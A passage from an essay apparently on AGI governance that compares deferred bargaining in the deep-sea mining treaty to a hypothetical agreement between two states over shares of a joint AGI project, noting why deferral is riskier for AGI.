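The United States is also opening its own waters to mining, where the Authority has no jurisdiction. In November a company bid $6 million for exploration rights over 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre (Tomassoni, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, 2026). Ten days later a federal court halted the administration's Pacific mining plans because regulators had not assessed the risks to endangered species (Common Dreams, *After First Deep-Sea Mining Auction, Court Affirms 'Reckless' Trump Plan Violates US Law*, 2026).

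Deferral therefore left most of the disagreement unresolved. It brought most industrial countries into the treaty and did little harm while nobody was ready to mine. But members still have to agree on the payments, and they now also disagree about environmental harm, which has led dozens of governments to call for a pause. The country with the strongest alternative to the treaty never joined, and its companies can try to mine without waiting for the Authority.

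A and B might also want to defer terms. Suppose they start a joint project now and agree to set their shares in 2031. A expects the evidence by then to justify a share of 65 for itself, and B expects it to justify 55. Both sign because each expects more than it had demanded (60 for A and 50 for B), even though their expectations add up to 120. In effect, they have made a bet without specifying the stake. The 80/20 contract at least specifies what the loser must accept, whereas under deferral the disappointed state can reopen the whole argument or leave.

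Deferral would still be useful for matters that neither state can yet judge, such as how to price a kind of AI service that does not exist. The states could limit the danger of deferring by agreeing now on minimum shares and on a default division that applies if the later talks fail. A deadline alone is not enough. The seabed treaty's two-year rule set one for the council but did not supply the missing rates.

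Delay was also safer for the seabed than it would be for AGI. Nodules stay where they are, and one company's mine leaves plenty for others. If AGI gives its first owner a large military advantage, the states may learn what they need to know to agree on shares at the same time as one of them gains the power to ignore the other. A seabed miner also needs lenders and customers, who may hesitate if other countries regard the mine as illegal. A state that could use AGI at home would depend much less on other countries' recognition.
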